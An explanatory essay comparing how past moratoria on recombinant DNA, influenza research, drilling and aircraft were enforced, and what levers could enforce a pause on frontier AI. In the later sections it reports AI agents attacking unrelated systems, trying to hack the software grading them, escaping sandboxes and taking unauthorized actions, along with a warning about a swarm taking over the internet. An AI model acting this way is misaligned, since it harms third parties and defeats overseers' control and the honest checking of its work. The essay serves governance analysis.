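# What Enforced Past Research and Reactor Moratoria, and What Could Enforce One on Frontier AI

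## What makes a moratorium bind

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, usually until someone has answered a stated question about its safety. Past moratoria on risky technology have relied on different means of making people stop. In 1974 and 1975, molecular biologists agreed among themselves to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The US government has at times withheld research funding from gain-of-function experiments, which here means experiments likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Nuclear regulators can stop a reactor by declining to license it. The agreement, the funding and the licence are all levers, meaning things a person or body can withhold or impose to make others stop.

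Regulators may need a way to enforce a moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, if no developer can argue convincingly that its next model is safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, tests before release do not reliably predict how much risk a model poses in use. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacks tools for pacing automated AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

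### The announcement and the force behind it

A government can announce a halt that it cannot enforce, and a halt can also take effect without being announced. Both happened to oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico within a year. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Department of the Interior announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, dated 28 May 2010. On 22 June the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2010) prohibited the department from enforcing it. As Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, the judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department had a moratorium it could not lawfully enforce until it withdrew the ban and issued a second one to the same effect. An appeals court later held that the injunction had applied only to the first ban.

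The Secretary of the Interior lifted the second ban on 12 October 2010, but hardly any deepwater drilling resumed, because companies still needed permits and the department was not processing applications. Before the spill, it had processed an application in two weeks on average. By February 2011, when the same court decided *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, five applications in which the drilling contractor Ensco had a stake had been waiting between four and about nine months, and Ensco had sent a rig to French Guiana.

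### Six tests for a lever

Whether a halt will bind depends on the means of enforcing it rather than on the announcement. Six questions describe that means: who controls it, what it withholds, whom it reaches, what happens if nobody acts, how breaches are discovered, and what consequences a breach brings. A building permit is a familiar example.

The town's building department controls building permits, and like anyone with such control, it has its own interests and superiors. A department that wants new housing will be slow to refuse a permit, and a court can overrule it. The department can withhold legal permission but not bricks, so a determined owner can pour the foundations anyway. If a bank declines to lend for the same house, the owner may be physically unable to build it, though another bank may agree to lend. The permit rule covers everyone who builds inside the town limits but no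 one who builds in the next county.

If the building department does nothing, the owner has no permission to build a house. Breaches are easy to spot because a house stands in plain view, neighbours complain and inspectors visit at set stages of the work. An owner who quietly rewires a basement is much more likely to escape notice. Penalties range from a fine to a stop-work order to, at worst, demolition. Whether they deter a breach depends as much on what the owner stands to gain as on how severe they are. A developer who expects to make millions from a tower may accept a modest fine and build anyway.

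A lever can do well on most of the tests and still fail. A rule with severe penalties but no means of detection stops only people who would obey it anyway, and perfect surveillance achieves little if those watching have no power to act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an enforceable pause on large AI training, relies on a similar idea. It combines technical containment, a system for tracing computing power, and regulatory force, and compares them to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if any one fails.

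### Stopping by default and stopping by order

The fourth of the six tests distinguishes the levers most. It is whether a lever stops an activity unless somebody acts to allow it (a default stop) or lets it continue unless somebody acts to stop it (an active stop). A building permit requirement is a default stop. A health inspector's power to close an open restaurant is an active stop, because the restaurant stays open if the inspector is ill, unsure or afraid of a lawsuit.

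American administrative law has a precise version of this distinction. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary and judicially reviewable permission, under a statute, to do what the statute would otherwise prohibit. They place permits on a spectrum from exemption to prohibition. "Specific" permits are near the prohibition end, where an activity is "prohibited until permitted" and each applicant has to persuade the agency. "General" permits are near the exemption end, where a whole class of activity is "permitted until prohibited". Under one common design, a company notifies the agency of its plans and can proceed unless the agency intervenes. This design relies on an active stop, even though officials may call the result a permit.

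Railways learned early to make stopping the default. Perez cites the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which a guard warned trains of an obstruction by clipping detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go forward cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A system that stops only when it receives a signal keeps running if the signal is missing or misread. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed control-room alarms to a familiar fault, and the gas release killed four workers.

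An active stop can become a default stop once it is imposed. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, following two crashes and two days after China grounded it. Until then, the aircraft could fly unless a regulator objected. Afterwards, no airline under the order could fly it until the agency was satisfied. When the agency lifted the ban in November 2020, it issued a directive listing the repairs each aircraft needed before its next flight. Starting an active stop is the hard part, because the official has to act first, on incomplete evidence, against an activity that people already profit from.

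The distinction matters so much for AI because it determines what happens when nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous. On the same evidence, the developer waits under a default stop but proceeds under an active stop. Training a frontier model in the United States requires no federal permission, so at present a developer in that situation would probably proceed.

Default stops have drawbacks, though. Biber and Ruhl point out that permits act as barriers to entry, favour firms that already hold one, and burden small applicants most, because much of the expense is fixed. They think specific permits are worthwhile mainly where the possible harm or benefit of each project is large. An agency also cannot always stop an industry by not acting, and how long it can delay depends on the statute. In the Ensco case, the court found that the law obliged the department to decide, and wrote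 that "Not acting at all is not a lawful option." It gave the department thirty days to rule on the five applications. It did not order approval, so the department could still refuse them, but it would have to do so openly and defend the refusal.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Whether any lever of either kind can work on AI depends on how developers build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes overlapping stages of development. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model, which processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This computation, the core of a training run, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained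 GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

Next comes post-training, in which developers refine the model on selected material and reward good answers, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and release it to their own staff, to customers, or both. Afterwards they monitor the product and update it, often without repeating the expensive first stage.

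Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its unit, has a theoretical top speed of about 2×10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A hundred thousand H100s running at that speed without interruption would take about 29 days to reach 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Real chips run well below their theoretical speed, so the training would take longer.

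A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵, above which a developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, but does not have to stop training. The same hypothetical cluster would pass that threshold in about 14 hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the threshold for staying fixed while the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. Ansari also notes that the EU, like the United States under a reporting order it has since revoked, relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Even so, computing power has advantages as a target for regulation. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large runs need, suppliers can withhold chips, and FLOP, unlike ideas, can be counted.

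Very few companies work at this scale. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The central estimates ranged from the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for OpenAI to about 600,000 for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

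### Where an outsider could interrupt

An outsider could intervene in the chip supply, at the data centre, or during training, internal use or release. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated dozens of possible measures for technical readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. They call the ratings preliminary, and a high rating does not mean that anyone has the legal authority to use the measure.

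| Point of interruption | What an outsider could do | What could continue | Readiness of sample measures, by Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Refuse to make or ship chips | Work on chips already installed | Tracking shipments: high. Location checks built into chips: low |
| Data centre | Inspect sites, refuse computing time | Work at undeclared sites | Inspections: high. Moving all AI chips to declared sites: medium |
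| Training | Forbid runs above a compute threshold | Smaller runs, use of existing models | Defining a threshold: high. Limits enforced by the chip: low |
| Internal use | Restrict what a company does with an unreleased model | Training of the next model | Required reports on capabilities: high. Auditors inside the company: medium |
| Release | Forbid sale or publication | Internal use | Limits on publishing weights: high. Models that resist retraining: low |

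A stop applied at an earlier point in AI development prevents more work but is less selective. Withholding chips gradually slows all AI work, including harmless work. Shutting down data centres would take effect faster, and they are hard to hide. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, for example, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. But the same machines also serve customers. OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and running products for around a billion people, so a data centre owner who switched everything off would halt those products as well as work on the next model.

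To intervene at the training stage, an outside authority must learn of a run before it ends. It probably has no more than about nine months, since Epoch AI judges that longer runs make poor economic sense. Large runs are also not the only way to make models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which a threshold that counted only pre-training would miss.

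Internal use is the stage that outsiders see least, and it may matter most if AI systems begin doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then repeat the process. A company could pursue this recursive self-improvement with a model it never sells. A ban on release is easy to police because release is public, but it takes effect late. When the US Commerce Department issued a directive in June 2026 against foreign access to two Anthropic models, one had been on public sale for three days. Anthropic was able to withdraw both because customers reached them through the company's own service. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, neither the company nor the government could have recalled them.

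## Voluntary restraint by scientists, 1974 to 2013

The people who do risky work can also stop it themselves. In July 1974, eleven scientists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. No law backed the request and nobody inspected laboratories, yet the halt appears to have held for seven months. Influenza researchers tried a similar halt in 2012.

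### How the request came about

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and called Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and gave up the experiment.

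Within two years the technique had become much easier. Mertz and a colleague found a simple way to splice DNA. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, then used it to build new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety institute, reports that Berg later said making recombinant DNA could now "literally be a high school science experiment". Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

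Berg had reason to hurry because, according to the *Time* magazine article *Doomsday*, some scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had abandoned. On 17 April 1974 he and six others met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask everyone to stop such experiments.

Four more people signed before publication, not all of them only out of concern for safety. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), repeats an account of how Cohen came to sign. Berg had declined to put him on the committee. Cohen feared that a group with no plasmid specialists would single out his field, and he threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg invited him to sign, and later added Boyer and two Stanford colleagues. A public split with Cohen and Boyer, who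 had made the method work, would probably have ruined the appeal.

The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the document to look like a private letter among friends, so the group became an official Academy committee. Reviewers helped turn a draft that stressed the signers' sacrifice into a call for all scientists to join them.

### What the signers asked others to defer

The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and also in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

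- **Type 1:** building new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance not found in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

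The statement was more lenient about joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Scientists were to weigh such experiments carefully, but did not have to stop them. David Baltimore, one of the signers, later explained that this was partly strategic, because the case against those experiments was vaguer and pressing it would have made the whole statement harder to accept. The exemption left a valuable line of research open. Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had already put frog genes into *E. coli*, which suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture human insulin.

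### What replaced the halt

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last morning, Berg proposed that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and they agreed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people then voted against the organisers' provisional statement as a whole, including Cohen, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

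*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the final scheme, which matched four levels of containment to estimated danger. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and used only bacteria and plasmids that could not spread outside the laboratory. Breeding these weakened organisms was the meeting's main technical idea, because it could let scientists resume work that physical barriers alone could not make safe.

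A few experiments remained off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. The organisers urged scientists to follow the scheme until their countries had rules. The next day, 28 February, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for US laboratories with federal support, and the agency issued fuller guidelines in 1976.

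### The evidence that scientists complied

Histories of the episode usually report perfect compliance. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed" despite protests from many scientists. Grace reaches the same conclusion, but her source is a 1995 article by Berg and Maxine Singer, who both helped organise Asilomar. They were well placed to hear of a breach, but they also had good reason to remember the halt as a success.

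Some independent evidence suggests that scientists observed the moratorium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent the signers a 16-page memorandum in August 1974 and distributed hundreds of copies. He pledged to stop plasmid experiments he already had under way, and argued for tighter restrictions in some respects. Fredrickson, who drew on archives, recordings and interviews, reports no violation. This is decent evidence that prominent laboratories stopped, but much weaker evidence about obscure ones, since a scientist who quietly ran a forbidden experiment and never published it would have left little trace.

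The same community had not always kept its promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had made hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous, and the agency agreed that outside researchers should sign a memorandum of precautions before receiving samples. Some signed and then did not comply. Lewis's precautions took effort every working day, where no one who cared could see whether they were followed, whereas the 1974 letter asked scientists only to refrain from certain experiments.

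### Why the halt held

The field's small size helped. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes an interview in which Berg recalled discussing the hazards of genetic engineering over beer with some eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. Researchers also depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory supplied the enzyme that cut DNA, and Cohen had the most useful plasmid, so a request for supplies could reveal what someone was planning. This advantage was already fading as these materials came on the market.

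Peers could also shame anyone who broke the moratorium, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a paper describing a deferred experiment would have publicly revealed the breach. But Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that in most fields, peer pressure would have led researchers to take more care, not to stop. Scientists are also stricter about other people's work than their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry about tumour viruses because his career did not depend on the technique. The 1974 appeal was unusually persuasive because several signers were giving up experiments that they wanted to do.

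Funding probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to isolate. Baltimore estimated that the NIH provided upward of 90% of research funds at the time, and the NIH's director promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations the day Berg announced them. Researchers could see the danger of defying such a funder without an explicit threat. Still, the NIH did not enforce the halt, and Grace takes this as a sign that informal pressure was enough. In France, by contrast, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974, so French compliance is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

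The fear of regulation is easiest to see at Asilomar. Baltimore warned on the first day that if the scientists could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin described how they might be liable for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. That helps explain why they accepted strict safeguards the next morning, but not why they had already obeyed the moratorium for seven months. They may have had a more general fear of regulation before then, because in 1974 the US government had banned federally funded research on fetuses, which gave biologists a recent example of what politicians could do.

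The design of the halt may have mattered as much as any outside pressure. It covered a narrow set of experiments and left attractive alternatives open, and people expected to settle its future at a planned meeting. Even so, they were growing impatient by the end. On the second day at Asilomar, Watson called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked what had changed in six months. Watson later described the delay as depressing because nobody could tell him whether it would last months or years.

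### A patent application during the halt

Little immediate money was at stake in July 1974, but that was changing. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, had read a newspaper article about the frog-gene experiment and seen its commercial potential. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should not leave the profits to private industry. Cohen filed an internal invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the letter he had signed appeared in print. In November, with a legal deadline approaching, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method.

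The patent application made the scientists' restraint look less disinterested, although it did not break the moratorium, which covered experiments, not property rights. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow objected that the NIH had paid for most of the work. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that there was concern about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most people at the conference seem not to have known about the application, and Cohen refused to discuss it with a co-author who asked.

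The US patent office approved most of the claims on the method in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, a month after the halt ended. In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. A race to clone the insulin gene followed, and in 1977 a rumour led the University of California, San Francisco, to discover that one of its researchers had used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. Yi describes this as a mistake about the rules, but even honest mistakes of this kind are more likely when a rival may finish first.

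Commercial competition became strong only after the halt ended, so the events of 1974 cannot show whether scientists would have kept waiting if a competitor could have taken the market in the meantime.

### The influenza pause of 2012

The second case concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes from person to person but had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported making H5N1-derived viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. The NIH had funded both groups. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out details that might let others repeat the work.

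On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, while governments and scientists discussed how such work should proceed. Surveillance and research on naturally occurring strains continued. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended a longer halt, and the researchers did not restart when the 60 days ended. The pause lasted until 23 January 2013.

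The pause did not prevent the creation of the kind of virus that had caused the alarm, because the two groups had already made theirs. Both papers came out in full during the pause, after the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. The researchers deferred only the follow-up work.

Forty scientists ended the pause in another joint letter, arguing that it had served its purpose in some countries. They wrote that laboratories should still wait in countries that had not settled their conditions for the research, including the United States, and that US-funded projects abroad should wait too. Although the pause was voluntary, the main funder's decision therefore determined who could resume work.

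Others thought the researchers had ended the pause too soon. The signers had not needed any outside body's agreement to restart. In March 2013, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, argued in *Nature* that governments and funders still had to confront the risks. In August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9. The following year, the US government itself paused funding for such work.

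### Whether scientists can govern themselves

Berg and Baltimore regarded Asilomar as proof that scientists could act responsibly before anyone was hurt. Berg argued that scientists had won public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of research they had every incentive to continue. The scientists published their request three months after the meeting in Massachusetts, probably faster than any legislature would have acted.

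Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, told the conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later faulted the organisers for inviting few experts in public health and none in environmental protection, and for keeping military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Baltimore and Berg defended the narrow agenda, saying the meeting could not have reached agreement without it. Both sides may be right. People who share a profession and want the work to continue can agree more easily, but for the same reason their agreement may not reflect what everyone else would accept.

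The strongest evidence that such restraint can last without pressure from a funder comes from industry. Companies did not need NIH money, yet Berg believed that they followed the later safety rules more closely than universities did. He thought neighbours would have picketed and closed a plant known to ignore the rules. But this was still outside pressure, and following the rules let companies continue profitable work that a halt would have required them to give up.

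Neither case tested a long halt. The first lasted seven months and the second a year, and the participants in both expected to resume work. Grace finds it unclear whether the scientists would have closed down a large part of their field if the hazards of recombinant DNA had looked worse in 1975. The early dissent from Watson, Cohen and Lederberg suggests that many would have resisted. The record supports only the claim that scientists can start a halt quickly and sustain it for about a year if it covers few experiments. Rules that lasted for decades were tied to public funding almost from the start.

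### Voluntary restraint under the six tests

| Test | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Leading researchers, with the National Academy's backing | The researchers doing the experiments |
| What it withholds | Their own work and the approval of their peers | Their own work and the approval of their peers |
| Whom it reaches | Anyone in the field who cared about its good opinion | The signers, and others only through peer pressure |
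| What happens if nobody acts | Work continues until someone calls a halt; the halt then has no fixed end | Work continues until someone calls a halt; the halt then expires after 60 days |
| How breaches come to light | Publications, gossip and requests for materials | Publications, gossip and funders' knowledge of projects |
| What a breach costs | Reputation, and perhaps future grants | Reputation, and perhaps future grants |

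The difference in the fourth row mattered less than it might have, because the influenza researchers did not restart when their 60 days ran out. Discussions were continuing, and the funders of much of the work had not settled their own conditions. A fixed end date makes it easier for people to join a voluntary halt, but it also lets any of them leave once it passes without breaking a promise.

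## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

The molecular biologists who stopped work in 1974 would have risked their peers' disapproval by continuing, and waiting put little money at stake. Frontier AI developers form an even smaller community, and many of their leaders have worked together. But they sell competing products, raise their own money and can deploy a new model without publishing anything. Since 2023 they have faced repeated calls to stop or slow down, and have made some promises.

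### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

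Unlike the 1974 appeal, this one came mostly from people who would not have to stop any work of their own. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, no leading developer announced a pause, and governments imposed no moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Musk launched xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI.

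Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the proposed pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody could say what developers would do with the extra months. Models at the time could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so he compares studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The objection is fair about research, but a pause could also have given governments time to write rules.

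### Promises to stop at set danger levels

Companies next tried setting conditions for a pause in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels similar to the containment levels of biology laboratories. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. If a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause training until it had them. OpenAI adopted a comparable framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

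Under these policies, development was supposed to stop unless the safeguards were ready. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite its policy. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also dropped the commitment because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards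 by itself. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

The argument about competitors has some merit, but any competitor can make it, including the least careful one. A promise to pause matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to revise the promise. A company that needed a regulator's licence might have had the same doubts about its tests, but it could not have exempted itself from the licence requirement.

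### From pausing to pacing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including Meta's chief scientist, described the same bind, in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the US government got involved. Unlike the 1974 letter, the statement did not commit its signers to stop anything.

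Amodei went further on 12 September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He took this position because recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

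He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He said explicitly that it did not mean halting training, so his proposal was not a moratorium.

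Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all expressed support the same day, though Altman ruled out stopping. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and proper arguments for a model's safety are costly.

Others refused, including Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who thinks that competition will push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, has said that AI companies should run as fast as they can. A slowdown by the other four leading developers would therefore have left out Meta, though some of Meta's senior researchers had signed the July statement.

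### What the companies did

Anthropic and OpenAI had already interrupted some of their work by then. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the incidents at Anthropic involved models being tested without their normal cyber safeguards. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave pretraining researchers security work too. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineers began moving in April and that Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

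On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep software away from real systems. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

These interruptions were real and probably expensive, but they followed failures inside the companies, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

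On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced two steps that did not follow a particular failure (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

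Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has, it grows only about 20% in six weeks.

The 14-day wait is narrower still. It restricts one internal use of a new model and does not prevent Anthropic from selling the model or training another. But it applies to the activity that worries Amodei most, and it starts automatically, without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous.

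| Step | What the company promised | What it had done by early December 2026 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing in advance | Each reported pausing some training | Very little beyond the company's account |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic promised employee-like access; OpenAI said it would follow | Anthropic reported that evaluators had started | Whether evaluators are there, and whatever they are free to publish |
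| Pretraining delay at Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Reported that the delay was under way | Little until the next model appears, and then only roughly |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | No use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Announced the rule | Nothing without access to internal records |

The pretraining delay shows how hard verification can be. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether the company might have finished one set of pretraining runs and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. A data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is plausible for an outright lie, but a whistleblower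 is less likely to expose a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem. Anthropic already publishes model reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

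The evaluators would come from an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had started in December, or whether researchers had used a new model during its first 14 days. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

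Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR has neither power. An AI company decides what its evaluators can see, and it can end the arrangement. The evaluators make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, but what happens next depends on what they may say publicly and on whether anyone outside the company can act on it.

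### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

AI companies could respond to competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together. The scientists of 1974 faced little legal risk in making such an agreement, but AI companies would face more because, unlike the scientists, they sell rival products.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone suing under it must first prove an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not violate the section, and neither do two companies that each slow down after watching the other. Companies that promise each other to slow down have made an agreement, even if nobody signs anything.

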